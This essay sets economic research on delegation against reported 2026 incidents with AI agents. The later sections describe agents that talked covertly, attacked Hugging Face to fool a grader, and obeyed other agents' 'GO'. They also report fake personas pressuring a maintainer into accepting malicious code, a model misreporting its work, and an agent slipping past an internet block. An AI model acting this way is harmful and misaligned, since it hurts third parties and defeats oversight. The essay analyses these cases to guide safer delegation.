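### Technology that informs and technology that connects

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) argues that economists should not treat computers and communications as one technology. Easier access to information lets people on the spot solve more problems themselves, while easier communication lets them ask someone above. The paper gives the example of nurses, who over the past century have taken over diagnoses that once needed a doctor. Its other example is the ambassador in a distant country, who a century ago could make decisions about war and peace because asking his government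 took too long, but now can call home and decides very little.

Their model is a version of Garicano's, in which workers handle common problems and pass rare ones to a manager. Here the worker also has to pay to learn how to solve each kind of problem. Let k be the cost of learning, h the manager's time per question and m the cost of that time. It makes sense for the worker to keep learning until the next kind of problem costs as much to learn as it saves in questions:

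k = h·m·f(z),

where z is the range of problems the worker already knows and f(z) is how often the next kind comes up.

Suppose this frequency falls in a straight line from the most common problem to the rarest, so that f(z) = 2(1 − z). The share of problems the worker asks about is then (k/2hm)². If that share starts at 16 per cent, halving the cost of learning reduces it to 4 per cent, and the manager can help four times as many workers. If the time per question is halved instead, the share rises to 64 per cent. Each question takes half as long, but each worker asks four times as many, so the manager can help only half as many workers. With other patterns of problems, less time per question could let the manager help more workers.

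Bloom and colleagues tested the model on about 950 manufacturing plants in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked who set the pace of work on the factory floor and who allocated the tasks. A separate commercial database recorded which technologies each firm used:

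| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy | Workers' autonomy | Plant manager's span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide databases of orders, stocks, machine failures and so on | 0.19 standard deviations higher | not part of the main test | not part of the main test |
| Computer-aided design and manufacturing | not part of the main test | higher | wider |
| Internal data networks connecting sites | 0.19 standard deviations lower | lower, but within the range of chance | no clear change |

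Databases and networks, which firms often adopt together, were thus associated with opposite changes in who made decisions. This counts against simpler explanations. If computers mainly helped headquarters monitor everyone, both technologies should have been associated with less autonomy, and if they mainly helped plants coordinate with one another, both should have been associated with more.

The effects are modest. Bloom and colleagues calculate that average autonomy would rise by 0.038 standard deviations if the share of firms with these databases rose by 20 percentage points. They call this substantial because it matches the effect of a 38 per cent rise in the share of employees with degrees, but it looks large in that comparison partly because degrees only weakly predict autonomy in their data. Workers seldom had much say, making most of the decisions about who did which task in only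 about 12 per cent of cases.

Most of these results are correlations. To look for a causal effect, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading seller of company-wide databases, has its headquarters. Firms nearer Walldorf were more likely to have such a database, and their plant managers had more autonomy. From this they estimated that installing SAP's system raises autonomy by 1.8 standard deviations, about nine times the simple correlation. The margin of error is very wide, so the estimate supports the direction of the effect but hardly its size. A similar test using telephone-line prices gave the expected result for networks, though Bloom and colleagues admit that both tests are less powerful than they would like.

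The study measured who made decisions at each plant but did not measure the plants' performance. Its model assumes that firms delegate when doing so benefits them, and that workers and managers want the same thing. Adding the plant manager's bonus to the analysis hardly changed the results. This gives some reassurance that the results are not explained by Prendergast's theory that firms combine delegation with pay for results, although Bloom and colleagues call their test crude.

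### Firms in a recession

The 2008 financial crisis made it possible to compare the performance of firms that had delegated different amounts before it began. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) sets out two opposing predictions. The "localist" view is that a crisis makes local information more valuable, so firms that let plant managers make decisions should do better. The "centralist" view is that a crisis requires painful decisions, such as closing a plant, that only headquarters will make, so centralised firms should do better.

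Aghion and colleagues used two large datasets, one on firms in ten rich countries and one on American establishments. In the sectors that the crisis hit hardest, firms that had given more power to their plants outperformed centralised ones and were more likely to survive. They measured the damage to a sector by the fall in its exports and by how durable its products were, since customers can put off buying a machine more easily than a loaf of bread. They got similar results with measures of turbulence, such as how quickly products were introduced and dropped.

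The firms had chosen their structure before the crisis, so the crisis could not have caused it. Decentralised firms may still have differed in other ways, such as having more capable plant managers. Aghion and colleagues tested two rival explanations, managers' fear of bankruptcy and changes in the cost of coordination, and neither accounted for the result. In a working-paper version, they estimated that differences in organisation explained about 15 per cent of the differences in countries' growth after the crisis. That would be a large effect for something so far from economic policy, but the estimate stretches results about firms to cover whole economies.

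Aghion and colleagues expect delegation to be the wrong choice in many environments, so firms in calm markets would have little to gain from copying decentralised rivals. The advantage also comes from a fairly limited kind of delegation. A plant manager who can buy a machine without asking still has a spending limit, a product range and a boss who can dismiss him. The data don't cover managers with open-ended goals, so they fit the case for goals within fixed limits better than the case for unlimited goals.

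### Buying paper and pens in Punjab

A field experiment in Pakistan avoids the problem that firms choose how much to delegate. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat reported it in 2021 in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*. They worked with the government of Punjab and 600 officers in 26 districts who bought supplies for public offices. A government accounting office had to approve a purchase before paying for it. This was meant to prevent corruption, but it also let the accountants delay payment.

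The researchers randomly gave some officers more autonomy. These officers got cash they could spend without prior approval, and the accountants could ask them for only a fixed list of documents. Other officers could earn a bonus for good performance, some got both the autonomy and the chance of a bonus, and the rest carried on as before. Many of the purchases were generic items such as paper and pens, so the researchers could compare the prices that different officers paid for much the same thing.

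Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9 per cent without reducing quality. The saving was larger where the accountants tended to leave approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall. They worked only where the accountants did not delay approvals, since an incentive to buy well is of little use to an officer who cannot get a purchase approved.

This is the best evidence in the section that delegation can improve results, but the improvement came from taking power away from a particular kind of monitor, and it was smaller where the monitor worked promptly. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is a person who must approve every command, delays the work and, like Anthropic's testers, misses most of the dangerous commands. Removing that person's veto may well improve results, but this evidence doesn't show that removing someone who reads plans carefully would also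 improve them.

The purchases were also small, so an officer who paid too much for paper did limited harm. The 9 per cent already includes whatever the officers with more autonomy wasted or stole, but it is weak evidence about work where one bad choice could cost more than all the savings combined.

VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, recommends giving officers more freedom and rigorously auditing their purchases afterwards. It warns that autonomy might eventually attract dishonest people to the job, which a short experiment would not detect. That danger doesn't extend to AI agents, because they do not apply for jobs. The recommendation about audits still applies to agents when a mistake can be corrected later, such as an overpayment that an auditor can recover, but an audit may come too late for a deleted database.

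### Ordering aims instead of movements

The Prussian army faced an extreme version of the ambassador's problem. By the mid-nineteenth century, its forces were too large and too spread out for one commander to see, and a rider could take hours to deliver an order. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, thought an order should contain only what a subordinate could not decide for himself. A commander would state the aim, and the officer on the spot would choose how to achieve it. This was later called *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics.

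Moltke had the telegraph, but it was unreliable near the fighting. On the night before the battle of Königgrätz in 1866, he had to send a mounted officer to bring one of his armies to the field. He also saw the danger of a good connection, writing that no commander was worse off than one who had to account for his plans every hour, whether to an official at his headquarters or through a telegraph wire.

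Prussia won that war and the next one, against France, but its generals' independence sometimes did harm. In August 1870, General Karl von Steinmetz moved his army across another's line of march and later ordered attacks at Gravelotte that led to heavy casualties. He lost his command in September. Delegation depended on officers' training as much as on the wording of their orders. Those who used their freedom well had usually spent years in the same schools, war games and staff exercises, where they learned what Moltke would probably want.

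A century later, better communications produced the opposite complaint. An American captain fighting on the ground in Vietnam might have his battalion commander circling above him in a helicopter and more senior officers higher up, all on the radio. In *Tactical Generals* (2009), the defence analyst Peter Singer described a four-star general who watched live video from a drone for two hours and then personally decided what size of bomb to drop.

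The general's involvement is partly defensible, because he would have to answer for any civilians killed. But he could not spend those two hours on the rest of the war. Easy communication let him direct one small action but did not give him any more attention, and he seems to have used what he had on whatever was on the screen.

In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld argued that an organisation short of information can either gather and process more, or arrange the work so that each part needs less. He thought armies had generally done better with the second approach. However, the German army lost both world wars despite keeping its tradition of independent command. Van Creveld's judgement also rests on selected campaigns, and it is hard to separate the effect of command from that of railways, weapons and troop numbers.

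### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent can report what it is doing at any moment for almost nothing, which the ambassador's example suggests should bring decisions back to the centre. But in Bloom and colleagues' model, the cost of communication, h, is the manager's time. An agent can send a question instantly, while a person may still need six minutes to understand and answer it, so h has fallen much less than the price of a message. The cost of learning has fallen a great deal, because an agent can read a whole program in minutes. In the earlier example, if learning cost a tenth as much, the share of problems the worker asked about would drop from 16 per cent to 0.16 per cent. On this model, AI agents should get more autonomy than human workers, provided that they ask for help when they need it and pursue what the supervisor wants.

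Complete records of an agent's actions favour closer direction. Bloom and colleagues cite research by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard on American trucking, where on-board computers made it cheaper to monitor how carefully drivers drove. Firms responded by bringing more haulage in-house and delegating less. But those computers reduced a journey to a few figures that a manager could read at a glance, whereas an agent's log can run to thousands of actions. Software can flag only the problems it has been told to look for or can recognise.

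Agents also act faster than a person can reply, which seems to put their supervisors in Moltke's position. I​n fact, the comparison holds only for some work. Moltke's difficulty was that the battle changed while his order was on the road, so what matters is how the delay compares with the time the facts stay the same. Suppose that an answer arrives after a delay t, and that the facts change at random, once every T on average. The chance that the answer still fits is e^(−t/T). The numbers below are invented, but the contrasts are realistic:

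| Situation | Delay (t) | Average time between changes (T) | Chance the answer still fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order carried by a rider during a battle | 4 hours | 1 hour | 2% |
| Order given by radio | 1 minute | 1 hour | 98% |
| Answer to an agent working alone on a program | 6 minutes | 40 hours | over 99% |
| Answer to an agent sharing a program with many others | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 5% |

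The formula does not include the agent's own speed. If nobody else is changing the program, the agent can wait for the supervisor, and little is lost except time. Speed becomes a reason to delegate when something else is also moving fast, such as a market, an attacker or other agents. When it is other agents, the supervisor can instead give groups of them separate copies of the program, as Sumner did. This is van Creveld's second approach, and it left Sumner's directions in place.

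Some benefits of delegating to people may not carry over to AI agents. People often work harder and find out more when their decisions count. In Aghion and Tirole's 1997 theory of authority, a subordinate with the right to decide has more reason to learn the facts. Part of what plant managers and procurement officers did with their freedom may have come from this extra effort. An AI agent might investigate a problem just as thoroughly when someone else makes the final choice, in which case letting it decide would not increase its effort. None of the studies separates the effect of motivation from that of better use of local knowledge, so nobody knows how much of the 9 per cent saving in Punjab would have remained if the officers had been software.

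The officers in Punjab also made different mistakes from one another. Suppose that each of 600 buyers has a one per cent chance of falling for a dishonest supplier. If they judge independently, about six will be cheated, and that loss is easy to absorb. If all 600 are copies of one AI model reading the same offer, they may all accept it one time in a hundred and nearly always all reject it otherwise. The average loss is the same, but using copies occasionally produces a disaster. Copies also have an advantage, because a supervisor who learns how one interprets an order has learned something about all of them, whereas Moltke needed years of common schooling to make his officers that predictable.

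### Evidence from firms that use AI

The figures on AI use in firms do not establish whether organisations that delegate more do better. OpenAI's figures for Symphony and Anthropic's figures for its own research come from companies that sell the agents, and neither set compares teams that delegate more with teams that delegate less.

Independent studies have different limitations. Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity rose far more than software releases, but the developers in their study chose whether to adopt AI tools, and those with promising projects may have been the keenest to do so. A separate study by He and colleagues had no similar company to compare with the one it examined. Both studies also measure the use of AI, which could mean anything from accepting suggestions to handing over a whole project. A firm that uses agents heavily but picks every task itself would look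 the same in much of these data as one that gives them goals.

The Punjab experiment suggests a better test. A large company could let AI agents buy routine supplies, randomly require prior approval for half of them, and compare the prices paid for identical items. It would learn fairly quickly whether approval was worth the delay. Rare losses would be harder to measure. If one purchase in 10,000 caused a serious loss, a trial with 5,000 unapproved purchases would have about a 61 per cent chance of including none. The company might then conclude that delegation was safe.

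## Whether AI agents stay within a broad goal

A budget and a list of limits protect a principal only if the agent keeps to them, and in several tests in 2026, agents did not. Sometimes the cause was a goal that no agent could have met. Sometimes agents ignored a limit they knew about, and sometimes they did things that no written limit ruled out. Better instructions can fix a bad goal or add a missing limit, but they do little about an agent that ignores its instructions.

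### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work without contact with the others.

About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to interact with it. They took control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

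Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI finding out why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced the attack to impossible tasks. In an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's programs, agents cannot get the flag by exploiting the weakness. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag without using the weakness.

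The agents had also read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. So they tried to find a way to fool the grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag they already had.

This differs from the first accounts, such as Fortune's (2026) report in July that the agents had been looking for answers. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 per cent were mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, and about 30 per cent were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day, still calls the search for solutions a primary driver. On either account, the agents were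 trying to get a passing score, while OpenAI wanted to know what they could do.

The investigators also had too little attention to analyze all the evidence themselves. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, so the percentages for motives are rough.

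### A goal with no honest way to finish

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI describes these tasks as lacking a "safe exit", meaning that an agent could keep trying but rarely gave up and reported that the task could not be done.

This failure is the easiest to fix. A Codex Goal, for example, should tell the agent to stop and report when it is blocked. OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

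Impossible tasks are only part of the explanation, though. Suppose OpenAI started 20,000 agents and 30 per cent of them had impossible tasks. Even if every agent on the message board had an impossible task, four-fifths of the agents with impossible tasks never joined the board.

That was probably due to a lack of opportunity rather than restraint. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. OpenAI found that the main drivers of the incident were agents that had done an exceptional amount of reasoning. An agent that works for days has more chances to find a way around its limits than one that works for minutes, so this is a particular worry when agents pursue goals unattended.

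### Limits the agents knew about

OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too.

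A few agents held back. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, meaning manipulating people to gain access. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. They searched the records and identified between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

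Some agents did stop to ask permission, but they asked other agents. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Simon's secretary takes instructions from an employer, but these agents often took them from other agents that had no authority over them.

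One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and many of its recipients passed work on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from that agent, directly or indirectly. A chain of supervising agents could spread a bad instruction in the same way. OpenAI says it is developing training to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, it announced that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and, in some tests, failed to disclose accurately what it had done. OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra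 înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report that relays Reuters.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had improved in another respect. It showed less "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult. *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, from the Greek outlet Reporter.gr, quotes Jain at greater length on the balance between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from becoming lazy when it meets obstacles.

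This trade-off complicates saving attention by giving agents goals. A supervisor with fifty agents wants them to get past obstacles without asking, but training models to do that may also train them to get past limits. Jain's remarks show that GPT-6.1 Astra fell below OpenAI's standard, though they don't show how often it went too far.

Delegation theory assumes that a worker cannot exceed a cap. If the earlier worker with a bias of 0.3 ignores the best cap at random in a share p of its jobs, the average loss is 0.054 + 0.036p. This is lower than the 0.083 loss from fixing the amount, unless the worker ignores the cap in more than four jobs out of five. An unreliable limit is still well worth having if crossing it means overspending a little, but it is a poor safeguard if crossing it once can mean breaking into another company.

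### A limit nobody thought to state

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had a different problem in the same month. It gave agents the goal of breaking into a simulated network, and allowed them to use the internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs:

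| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says several cases came close to causing it.

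According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the simulated networks and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. They also did not forbid deceiving people. AISI had not thought such instructions were clearly necessary for models trained to behave as people intend. A person hired for the same job would hardly need them, just as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's box carrier does not need a contract that mentions the vase.

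Badly stated goals were part of the cause here too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the information they needed.

The 8 per cent rate was measured under unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and its monitoring was not designed to follow the test in real time. Willison finds it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. The ten runs were not independent either, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models may therefore be smaller than it looks.

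AISI's main remedies are monitoring that can block an action as it happens and tighter controls on internet access. Both reduce the harm when an agent crosses a limit, whether nobody stated the limit or the agent ignored it, because neither relies on the agent's judgement. They are harder to apply to an agent that writes to customers or suppliers, because its job requires contact with outsiders.

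### From tests to ordinary work

Most of these agents were trying to break into something, which is not part of a refund agent's job. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reach customers either. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

The normal safeguards also seem to make a large difference. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that the model can be more than a hundred times less likely to do so when it runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is the best evidence that ordinary use is safer, although it comes from the company that sells the model and covers one kind of task.

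Results can vary widely between tests. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures for two released models. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model may learn to respect the kind of boundary used in one test and still cross another kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

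Agents in ordinary use stop to ask questions, sometimes so often that users complain, as Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit. The number of questions would be a poor measure of safety, because when an agent asks matters more than how often.

Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs a week and would go out of bounds in ten of them. If it asks about 100 jobs chosen at random, it will ask about one of those ten on average, and at six minutes a question, the supervisor will spend ten hours answering. If it asks about only 20 jobs, including nine of the ten, the supervisor spends two hours and can prevent nearly all the trouble. The Hugging Face agents would have done badly on this measure, because they often knew they were out of bounds, which is when asking would have been most useful.

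### Who pays when an agent goes too far

The more often agents go out of bounds, the greater the expected loss from giving them goals, and the better an agent has to be before doing so is worthwhile. Suppose that handing over a goal saves a supervisor an hour and a half per job, and that an hour of the supervisor's time is worth $100. If the agent goes out of bounds in 8.2 per cent of jobs, as in AISI's test, the $150 saving disappears once the average incident costs about $1,800. If the rate is a hundred times lower, the average incident would have to cost about $180,000 to cancel the saving. A firm can reasonably hand over many goals if the rate in its own work is close to the lower figure, but very few if it is close to the higher one.

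OpenAI's behaviour suggests that such costs slow delegation. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some of its training, moved staff to security and safety, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, with what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It then abandoned a product launch because of GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour. But OpenAI was under public scrutiny and dealing with its own models, so a customer that uses agents to chase unpaid invoices might react less strongly.

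The company also now says staff should pause the work after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default when people are unsure, whereas a tired supervisor who clicks "approve" lets the work continue. OpenAI may not yet be able to stop an agent that fast. According to Mint, a monitoring system issued an alert on 20 September that an agent in training had got around a block on internet access. The alert came after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more. In that time, an agent working at ten times human speed could do work that would take a person about 25 hours.

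Firms do not always bear all of these losses. In the example with the lower rate, a firm that pays a tenth of the damage would keep giving agents goals until an average incident cost $1.8 million. Hugging Face had to contain the attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability. If nobody had traced the attack to OpenAI, Hugging Face would have borne its own losses and OpenAI would have had much less reason to change anything.

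The damage can also become apparent long after the benefits. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, so a manager who reviewed their results in June would have seen the benefits and none of the damage.

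A firm whose agents can change only its own records will probably notice a mistake fairly soon, and will bear the harm itself. If its agents write to strangers or contribute code to shared projects, someone else may find the damage first, perhaps months later, and may never learn which firm's agents caused it.
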